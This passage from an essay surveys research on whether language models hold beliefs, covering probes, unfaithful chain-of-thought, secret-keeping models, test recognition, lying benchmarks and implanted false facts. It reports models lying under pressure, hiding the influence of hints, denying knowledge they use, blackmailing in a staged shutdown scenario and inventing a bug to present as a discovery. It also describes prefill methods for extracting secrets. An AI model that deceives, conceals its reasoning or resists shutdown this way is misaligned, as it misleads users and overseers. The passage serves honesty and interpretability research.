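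Changing the assistant's incentives also means changing its prompt, and Smith and colleagues show that a prompt meant to make a model lie can appear to change its belief instead. It therefore matters that the internal state stays the same, because if it changes along with the answer, the model may be honestly reporting a new belief.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A person with a name on the tip of her tongue can't produce it but would recognise it at once. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in language models. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

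*K*(*q*) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A model knows the answer fully if *K* is 1. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as its probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than any external score.

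One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of saying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

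Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40 per cent on average, by 57 per cent for Gemma and by 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

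Hadas Orgad, who also worked on *Inside-Out*, had already found some evidence for such a gap in 2024, when she and her colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers from a model. But this doesn't show that the model stores answers it never produces, because the probe chose only among answers the model had produced.

"Knowledge" in this sense can fall well short of belief. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.47 of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.08, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.07. It ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones, but someone with so little confidence in them would not believe that Volvo made the bus. Gekhman and colleagues also gave the probe an advantage by training it on labelled answers to the same kinds of question. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

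The evidence for failed retrieval is stronger when the model eventually produces the answer itself. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning in writing lets models answer simple factual questions that they effectively cannot answer otherwise, even though such questions need no chain of inference. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes, and part comes from writing down related facts that lead to the answer. If the model invents those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that using reinforcement learning to reward a model for its rare correct answers can make it give those answers reliably without teaching it new facts.

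The best models may now get facts wrong mainly because they fail to retrieve facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiles 13 models and estimates that the strongest encode over 95 per cent of the facts in its benchmark. They fail mostly on rare facts and on questions that reverse the direction in which they learned a fact, for example by giving the book and asking for the author.

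If the travel assistant gives the museum's correct hours after a little reasoning, we could say it had a standing belief about the hours but was slow to retrieve it. If only a probe can extract the hours, Stich's test of access counts against calling that information a belief.

### Reasons left out of written reasoning

A model's words can also conflict with its internal processing by leaving out what led to an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning had led models to exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged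 the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, on 498 questions with six similar kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had chosen this answer before, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of the 10,276 cases in which they switched to its answer. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

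These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in this experiment, almost twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same replies by a second method raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68 to 99 per cent. Some switches may also have had little to do with the hint's content, since adding any text to a prompt can change an answer.

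A model that doesn't mention the hint may be hiding its influence, or it may not represent that influence at all, like the people in the choice-blindness experiment who sincerely gave the wrong reasons. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the professor and 36 per cent for their own supposed earlier answer. This is evidence against the view that they were mainly hiding embarrassing reasons, because then we would expect them to leave out the answer key most often. However, the answer-key hint also included an instruction to use it, which may have made it harder to ignore. A more direct test would be to look for a representation of the hint's influence and check whether ablating that representation changes the answer.

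Young also found that models mentioned the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers (about 88 per cent against 29 per cent, using a rough keyword count). He suggests that they recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But the final answers may omit the hint simply because a reply to a multiple-choice question doesn't normally list everything that affected the choice. A model that discusses the hint in its reasoning has also put it into words, even if its final answer leaves it out.

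*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models' reasoning can misrepresent how they reach their answers even without planted hints. One sign is a model giving contradictory answers, such as yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the reverse question, and justifying each one differently. In such cases, the justifications probably did not determine the answers.

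Written reasoning can also lag behind the internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as the models reasoned. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The researchers call this "performative" reasoning, but a person who is fairly sure of an answer may also work through the steps before committing to it. On difficult science questions, the researchers found more signs of genuine reasoning. Almost all the responses in which the models wrote that they had changed their minds also had sharp shifts in the probe readings.

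### Models trained to keep a secret

Concealment is easier to identify when researchers know what a model is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal the instruction. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it, so it resembles the models that Cooney and colleagues trained later.

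The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. On new two-option questions where the better answer depended on the user's gender, the third model did about as well as an untrained version whose prompt stated the gender.

They then tried to extract the secrets. The most effective methods made the model continue a reply that began with words such as "My secret is:", or write the user's next message instead of its own. These revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90 per cent of the time. They worked less well for the secret word, partly because training had suppressed that particular English word. A forced opening has some of the weaknesses of a forced guess. But unlike a patient with blindsight, the gender model also uses what it knows without prompting, which supports the view that it has the belief and denies it insincerely.

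Reading the activations was less effective, because a model can often refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. Someone who never tells people her age can similarly decline to say it without thinking of the number. If a probe finds nothing while the model refuses, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the belief, since the belief may be dispositional and inactive at that moment.

An experiment can also err in the opposite direction, by making a model's secret unrealistically easy to read from its activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, training had biased the activations of two of the models towards their secrets. Cywiński and colleagues reduced this problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

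### Recognising a test

In the staged blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. Nobody had trained the model to hide its suspicions, and in 71 per cent of runs it later wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. In those runs, at least, the readings look more like thoughts the model had not yet written down than thoughts it was withholding.

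The Anthropic researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then called the scenario a test in only 3 per cent of runs. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, whereas it never did so without the ablation. In most of the other runs, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The ablated directions therefore affected what the model wrote and occasionally what it did.

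Even so, an active "fake" is not the same as the belief "this is a test". The same word appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug into code and present it as a discovery. In the first case "fake" presumably referred to the results, and in the second it referred to the model's own work. In the blackmail scenario, it could have referred to the company, the emails or the threat to shut the model down. We also can't tell from the word whether the model judged something to be fake or was only considering the possibility.

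The ablation narrows this down a little. Without those directions, the model reasoned as if the shutdown were real, as we would expect if it had lost the belief that the scenario was staged. But removing the concepts of a test and a simulation might also stop the model from considering whether the scenario was staged, whether or not it had already formed a belief about it. A more precise experiment would keep the concepts and change what they apply to, for example by making the model represent the rumours in the emails as fake and the company as real.

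Other researchers have used probes to look for signs that models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use in the activations of all six models it examined, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). Models that represented the difference better internally also tended to mention it more. But tests often have a recognisable style, so the activations could reflect that style without the model having concluded that it was being tested.

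*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalised evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to write that it is being tested. Much of what the J-lens found in Sonnet 4.5 would not qualify, because removing it almost eliminated the model's statements that it was being tested. The paper describes a model trained to print an unrelated marker whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and never to say so in words. This resembles asking the travel assistant to write "blue" if the museum is closed. However, training could link the marker to the typical features of tests without involving a belief. It would be stronger evidence if a model could follow a new instruction in the conversation to use some arbitrary word when it thought it was being tested.

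### Answers with and without pressure

Researchers usually measure lying by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 examples, each concerning a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. This method runs into difficulty if a model takes a scenario to be a test or a fiction, because a false statement it makes there may not be a sincere attempt to mislead anyone.

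"The MASK Benchmark" tests what a model believes by asking it a neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions for yes/no claims. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model is treated as having "no belief" and can't be counted as lying. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The model lies if this statement contradicts its belief, so a model that is sincerely wrong about the poverty rate isn't lying when it repeats the mistake.

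The models tested in early 2025 lied in 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2) of cases. Those models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful because it distinguishes lies from mistakes without reading activations. It also has some independent support. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's statements with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its answers about whether it had lied matched their judgments 84 per cent of the time.

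Still, a neutral question removes only the pressure the researchers added. A model trained to deny knowing its user's gender will deny it under neutral questioning too, and the benchmark would wrongly classify it as having no belief. The "no belief" category can also include both failed retrieval and inconsistent states, which call for different follow-up tests. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark includes no belief question for one of its six prompt types, because the prompt itself supplies the facts. Scoring those cases requires assuming that the model believes its instructions, when it might take them as part of a story.

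The pressured statement is not always an assertion either. A speechwriter who drafts a false claim for a minister may be doing something wrong without telling anyone that the claim is true. Ren and colleagues build the intention to mislead into their examples instead of checking whether the model has it. Smith and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive anyone or just playing a character.

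When a model answers without pressure, its answer is therefore a reasonable first estimate of what it believes about well-known facts that it has no standing reason to misstate. A more graded measure may help with harder cases. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a model's belief in an answer separately from its commitment to it. When prompts explicitly asked for incorrect content, the average belief in deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. For two models, Qwen and GLM, the gap also appeared when nobody had asked for a falsehood. A model playing a role might show such a gap, but an honestly mistaken model should not.

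### Speaking as Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied role-play by having models speak as historical figures. They compared false claims that each character would have accepted with equally false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, might have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Because both kinds of claim were false, a general tendency to treat falsehoods as true could not explain a difference between them.

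The researchers ran truth probes on the models and tested their behaviour in two ways. In one test, they had the model state a false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed, to see whether it would defend the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model used the claim in its reasoning.

A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it changed the model's representation of truth very little. Training on 300 questions answered in character also had little effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of the false claims by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims 14 per cent of the time. Both methods did have some effect, because the claims a character would have accepted scored higher than the ones it would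 have rejected.

The change was much larger in a model with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. False claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time. So two models can both assert falsehoods fluently but differ considerably in how much they rely on them.

The J-lens may reveal another sign of role-play. When Sonnet 4.5 played characters such as a cynic or a demon, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the J-lens readout just before the model began to speak, although the word "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversation. Neither word appeared in the readout when the model spoke as Claude.

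### Where the accounts of belief disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough method called Open Character Training, which trains a model on a character's worldview and on self-descriptions written in character. Llama then defended the false claims 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it defended false claims after the training that caused emergent misalignment. But its probe scores for those claims rose by only 0.12. If a model trained this way to be Darwin tells a user that the aether carries light, does it believe this?

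A representationalist will ask which internal state causes the model to defend the claim and reason from it. If the probe has found the representation of truth that the model uses, that representation has hardly changed, and the model probably does not believe in the aether. But training may have created another state that the probe does not detect and that plays the role of a belief. Researchers could test this by moving the representation of the claim towards "false" and checking whether the model stops defending the claim.

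A dispositionalist will give the probe much less weight. Someone who usually stands by a claim when challenged and usually draws conclusions from it does much of what a believer does. But the model backs down in over a third of challenges, so it looks like a case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. For a dispositionalist, a small change in the probe's score could not show that the model lacked the belief, though it might help predict what the model would say outside the role.

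An interpretationist has to choose between two combinations of belief and desire. The model may believe in the aether and want to tell the truth, or it may disbelieve in it and want to play Darwin well. The researchers prompted these models to play Darwin during testing, so both combinations predict that a model will defend the aether.

The combinations would lead to different behavior when staying in character interferes with another of the model's tasks. For example, a user could ask it to drop the role and help design a radio antenna that has to work. If it went back to modern physics, the interpretationist would conclude that it had been playing a part, while the dispositionalist could still say that it half-believed in the aether while the role lasted. If it kept reasoning from the aether, the interpretationist would have good grounds for attributing that belief to it, and the representationalist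 would have reason to look for a state the probe had missed.

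## Do a model's actions follow what it represents?

If the model trained to play Darwin defends the aether in conversation but ignores it when designing an antenna, the design is evidence about its beliefs that neither its words nor a probe could provide. Actions are harder to interpret than statements, though, because they depend on goals as well as beliefs.

Suppose the travel assistant represents the museum as closed on Mondays but books a Monday visit. The booking is consistent with that representation if the assistant's only goal is to please a user who insisted on Monday, but not if its goal is for the visit to succeed. Researchers looking for cases where a model fails to act on what it represents therefore have to estimate its goals as well as its beliefs.

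### A key, a door and some walls

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated both for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a text-based world. Each prompt shows a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. The model writes some reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down.

Probes on the activations estimate what the model represents about its location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together they give a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the game. To estimate preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. Each state *s* gets a value *g*(*s*), and the probability of a move is proportional to e^*g*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the state the move leads to. Software finds the values that best fit the model's actual moves.

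The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the probes decode a belief that the model is in one cell with probability 0.6 and in another with probability 0.4. Moving left leads to a state worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving right leads to states worth 1 and 4. The expected values are 1.2 for left and 2.2 for right, so a model that moves left has a gap of 1. If the belief always identified the correct cell, the best moves would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. The gap does not include the additional 0.6 lost to uncertainty about the cell.

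Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the probes became worse at reading its position after reasoning. On states they had not seen in training, they placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a sharper picture of the grid.

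These numbers are not very reliable. Averaging over many cells makes the four moves look more alike, so a vaguer belief tends to shrink the gap by arithmetic alone. The fitted values also predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so some of the gap may come from a poor estimate of the model's goal.

Two other findings don't depend on the fitted values. In three examples, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask for a move and for reports about the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's reports about its current state changed in only 14 of those cases. Evidently, most changes of plan didn't happen because a report had become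 right or wrong.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what does influence the model's choice, Okcu and colleagues gave it the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. It then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and at most 0.17 to the move it had originally made with that prompt. They also tried adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had been giving the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in under a tenth of cases.

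Editing activations had a much smaller effect. The researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at the last dozen tokens of the reasoning. The model then made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction of the same length. When they replaced the full activations at those tokens with activations from another decision, the model made the move from that decision in 20.8 per cent of cases at the layer where this worked best.

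This contrast is less surprising given that the added sentence names a move outright, while an edit to twelve positions leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, and attention can recover the original plan from it. Okcu and colleagues also chose this site because a readout there could predict how decided the model was. None of the targeted edits aimed at the model's representation of its own location, so their failure is little evidence about whether that representation guides its moves. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "repeat" and "switch" in Sonnet 4.5, they replaced the content that the model's choice depended on, and the choice reversed.

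### Good estimates and poor play

In a game with points, researchers can measure how much a model loses by ignoring information. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play repeated two-choice games against an opponent who chose option A with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and all earlier rounds, and they used a linear probe to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations.

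Suppose the opponent picks A 80 per cent of the time. If playing A earns the model 2 points against A and 9 against B, it can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 points. If playing B earns it 5 points against A and 1 against B, it can expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points, so B is the better reply. In about 95 per cent of games, all three models would have earned more by always making the best reply to the probe's estimate. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random to perfect play.

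One reason was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. The bias stayed with the letter A when the researchers rearranged the labels.

Sobotka and colleagues borrow the term "belief" from game theory and apply it to the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read from the activations at the moment of choice. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate. A simple predictor that saw only the game's history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, because counting past moves nearly gives the answer. The activations may therefore hold a tally that is no more a belief than the list of rounds in the prompt is.

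The models' own statements are better evidence of a gap. When asked, they could estimate the opponent's probabilities in words, and choosing the best replies to those estimates would also have scored higher than their actual play. But the prompt told them to answer with only a single letter, so they may have believed the estimate and failed at the multiplication needed to find the best reply. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt did not reliably raise their scores, which we would expect if they had trouble working out the reply.

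Models can also play well without a decodable belief. In a harder version of the game, the models had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced. The larger models chose the best reply most often in the condition where probes were worst at decoding the opponent's type. They may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without representing a type.

The gap also depends on the model. For GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, it largely closed with two choices and reopened with three.

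### One number behind sixteen answers

Economists often infer people's beliefs from their choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply this approach to nine language models. They ask whether a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, can account for everything a model says and chooses about one uncertain fact.

The models judged facts in three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each area had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. It gave a numerical probability in response to one prompt, a rating on a scale in response to two, and a decision in response to the other 13. Most of the decision prompts included a goal, such as treating a missed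 case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

The statistical model assumes that the same *z* lies behind all 16 responses, and that the responses have nothing else in common. The reported probability varies around *z*. Each decision follows

logit Pr(act | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). A higher *z* must therefore make the model more likely to act. Some restriction of this kind is essential, because a number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour at all.

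If β = 3 and α is set so that the model is equally likely to act or not when *z* equals some threshold, the odds of acting are the cube of the ratio of *z*'s odds to the threshold's odds. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for testing a patient is 1/3, or odds of 1/2. At *z* = 0.5, which is odds of 1, the odds of ordering the test are 2³, or 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. At *z* = 0.2, they are 1 to 8, a probability of 0.11.

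Suppose an observer thinks the hidden number *z* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2. After seeing the model order the test, the observer raises the probability that *z* = 0.5 to 0.89. A second prompt makes a missed case four times as bad, which lowers the threshold for ordering the test to 0.2. Under this prompt, the model would order the test with probability 0.98 if *z* were 0.5, and 0.5 if *z* were 0.2. The observer therefore forecasts a test with probability 0.89 × 0.98 + 0.11 × 0.5, or 0.93, up from 0.74 before seeing the first decision. If such forecasts keep coming true, *z* functions as a degree of belief.

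The most capable models' actions usually followed what they represented. Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, *z*, from one group of responses and used it to predict how another group would rank cases. It ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The forecasts remained accurate for a way of framing the decision, or a whole area, that the statistical model had not been fitted to, and adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. With the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability captured over 90 per cent of what all the other responses could predict.

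Weaker models were less coherent. Their probability threshold for acting was often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency.

A model can act predictably but not sensibly. If it were told to act when a probability reached 33 per cent but always waited for 60, it would still fit the formula perfectly. This helps to reconcile the result with the poor play that Sobotka and colleagues found, because they counted points, and a model loses points even when its mistakes are consistent. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study also required only comparing a probability with a threshold, whereas the games required weighing four payoffs.

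Like Hofweber and colleagues' measure of credence, *z* would mislead if the model lied consistently. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist who granted the results would have trouble denying belief, at least for the strongest models. However, Smolin and Wilder measure something closer to a judgement than to a standing belief. In two of the models, about half the variation in the probabilities reported for a single case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write first.

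### Falsehoods that researchers put there

When researchers try to create a belief in a model, they at least know what to look for. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

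If the model believed this claim, the belief should affect more than its answers about cakes. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

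Plausible falsehoods mostly passed these tests. The model used them in calculations only distantly related to them and defended them in argument, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. A model that had only read the claim in a persuasive prompt also used it in its work, but often gave it up under pressure. Direct edits to the weights, made with a descendant of the method that led a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, rarely changed answers to related questions.

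The model was less consistent about claims that contradicted basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it said the law was false. Much like the commuter who half-believes that his train leaves at 8.10, the model had some of a believer's dispositions but not others.

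An ordinary truth probe on the model's activations classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that came only from a prompt, which the model soon abandoned when challenged, so challenging the model was more informative here than probing it.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from true statements in general. The direction they found identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved even the claims that were identified, because the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the direction seems to have picked up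 this difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that believes whatever a special tag in its prompt contains. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then put new facts in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. With ten thousand training facts, the model acted on a new fact without citing the tag in 86 per cent of responses to simple questions, up from 9 per cent for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned the new facts more often than models trained on one fact at a time abandoned theirs.

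Sutradhar and Roger could not tell from behaviour alone whether the model believed the fact or had learned to go along with the tag, so they used the J-lens. When the original model processed text based on a false fact, the J-lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" in its middle layers. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This is evidence against the model silently disbelieving the fact, but the J-lens would give the same result if the model had stopped assessing the tagged claim. Sutradhar and Roger are also wary of their second stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. It could have taught the model to keep quiet about the source without changing what it believed.

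### Practising an answer that nobody asks for

These experiments all start from a belief and look for its effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts instead from what a model would say. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when it isn't interrupted.

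The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks and interrupted each attempt at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with some of Anthropic's published principles in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. This "counterfactual reflection training" applied only to the words of the answer, not to the work before or after it.

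The model then took two tests, neither of which asked it to reflect. In the first, an agent that failed to find a software bug has planted one, and the model must report on progress. In the second, the system prompt gives the model a professional role with a dishonest purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Another model scored the replies from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (outright deception). The researchers then ablated the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

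| Average dishonesty score | Planted bug | Dishonest role |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, with ablation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, the ablation removed nearly all the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the training worked through these concepts. On the dishonest roles, the ablation made the original model worse too. The trained model's advantage only fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit must have come through something other than these concepts.

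The result links what a model is disposed to say with how it acts when it doesn't say it, because nobody trained the model directly on honest reports. It doesn't show how general the link is. Training on thousands of thoughtful paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest in general, just as narrow training on harmful examples can make one worse in general. To test this, one could attach the same reflections to unrelated tasks and see whether the improvement shrank. The experiment also concerns principles more than beliefs about facts. A model in which "honest" has become more active may be more inclined to tell the truth about the bug, but it could represent the fact that the bug was planted equally well with or without that change.

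### How much failure can a belief survive?

People don't always act on their beliefs either. Smolin and Wilder note that people also change their answers when a question is reworded, and give inconsistent probabilities. A smoker can believe that cigarettes are likely to kill her, want a long life and still light another one. Her belief shows in other things she does, such as warning her children or paying for a course to help her quit, so nobody concludes that she thinks smoking is safe.

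The comparison supports attributing a belief to a model only if the belief also shows up elsewhere. The case is stronger if we can identify something that interferes with the belief, as the smoker's craving does. A model's preference for the letter A is one such interference. If its bad moves follow the letter when the options are relabeled, its estimate of the opponent may be intact but outweighed by that preference. Gendler similarly searched for a wallet she knew she had left at home, and this didn't cast doubt on what she believed.

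No fixed success rate separates models that hold a belief from models that don't. Suppose the travel assistant represents a museum as closed on Mondays and avoids Monday in 17 of 20 plans for a visit. An assistant that had no information about the museum and chose days at random would do about as well, because it would avoid Monday six times in seven. Now suppose that researchers change the represented closing day to Thursday, and most of the visits planned for Thursday move to other days. The assistant would then be using the representation, even if it still made occasional mistakes.

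The model that walks into a wall it can correctly describe should be judged the same way. If it usually avoids walls, a few collisions are lapses, and we can reasonably say it believed the wall was there. If it hit walls as often as an agent moving at random, its correct description would be the only sign of the belief, and a dispositionalist would want much more evidence before attributing the belief to it.

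## Do the unspoken representations belong to a single thinker?

Suppose the travel assistant plans around the museum's Monday closure but tells a user that the museum is open that day. If we ask what the assistant believes, we assume that a single thinker produced both the plan and the answer. In a large hotel, the concierge may know that the museum closes on Mondays while the receptionist tells guests it is open. Neither is lying, and the hotel has no single belief about the matter. A model could be divided in much the same way.

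Even an undivided model might not be the thinker. A novelist keeps track of what each character believes, and her villain may believe the museum is closed when she does not. So we need to ask both whether the contents a model can report and reason with form one system and whether they are the network's own thoughts or those of a character it portrays.

### What a global workspace would add

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes how a brain made of many separate processes could have one set of thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain the version they helped to develop. Specialised processors for vision, language and movement work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. The workspace selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them. Someone who smells gas can mention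 it, connect it with the pan she left on the stove and walk to the kitchen, because the same information reaches the processes behind speech, memory and movement. On this theory, being conscious of the smell means having that information available to all these processes, which Block calls access consciousness.

The workspace can hold only a little at once, which is why people concentrating on one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Information enters it through a sudden event called ignition, in which brain activity strengthens and spreads about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness. The activity from a weaker stimulus dies away. A stimulus at the threshold causes ignition on some trials and not on others, and partial ignition is rare.

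Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works as a global workspace in Claude. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long split this into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that Claude has a privileged set of representations, which it can report, reason with and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a privileged stream, unified by something such as shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens to it afterwards. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as global workspace theory defines it, which means that it has limited capacity, its contents help to select what enters next, and specialised modules all receive the same broadcast from it.

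The hotel has a privileged set if its staff can pass on and act on some of what they know, even if each of them keeps a private notebook. To have a stream, the hotel would need something like a shared whiteboard, and to have a workspace, it would need a small whiteboard that every department reads.

Butlin and colleagues think the swaps, the injected thoughts and the silent arithmetic are strong evidence for a privileged set of representations. But the J-lens selects directions by their influence on later words, so it could collect representations that have little else in common. Some might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for fiction, with a separate mechanism for each. The country swaps show that the model can use one representation to answer several questions, but not that the same mechanism handles both "France" and "42".

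### How much fits at once

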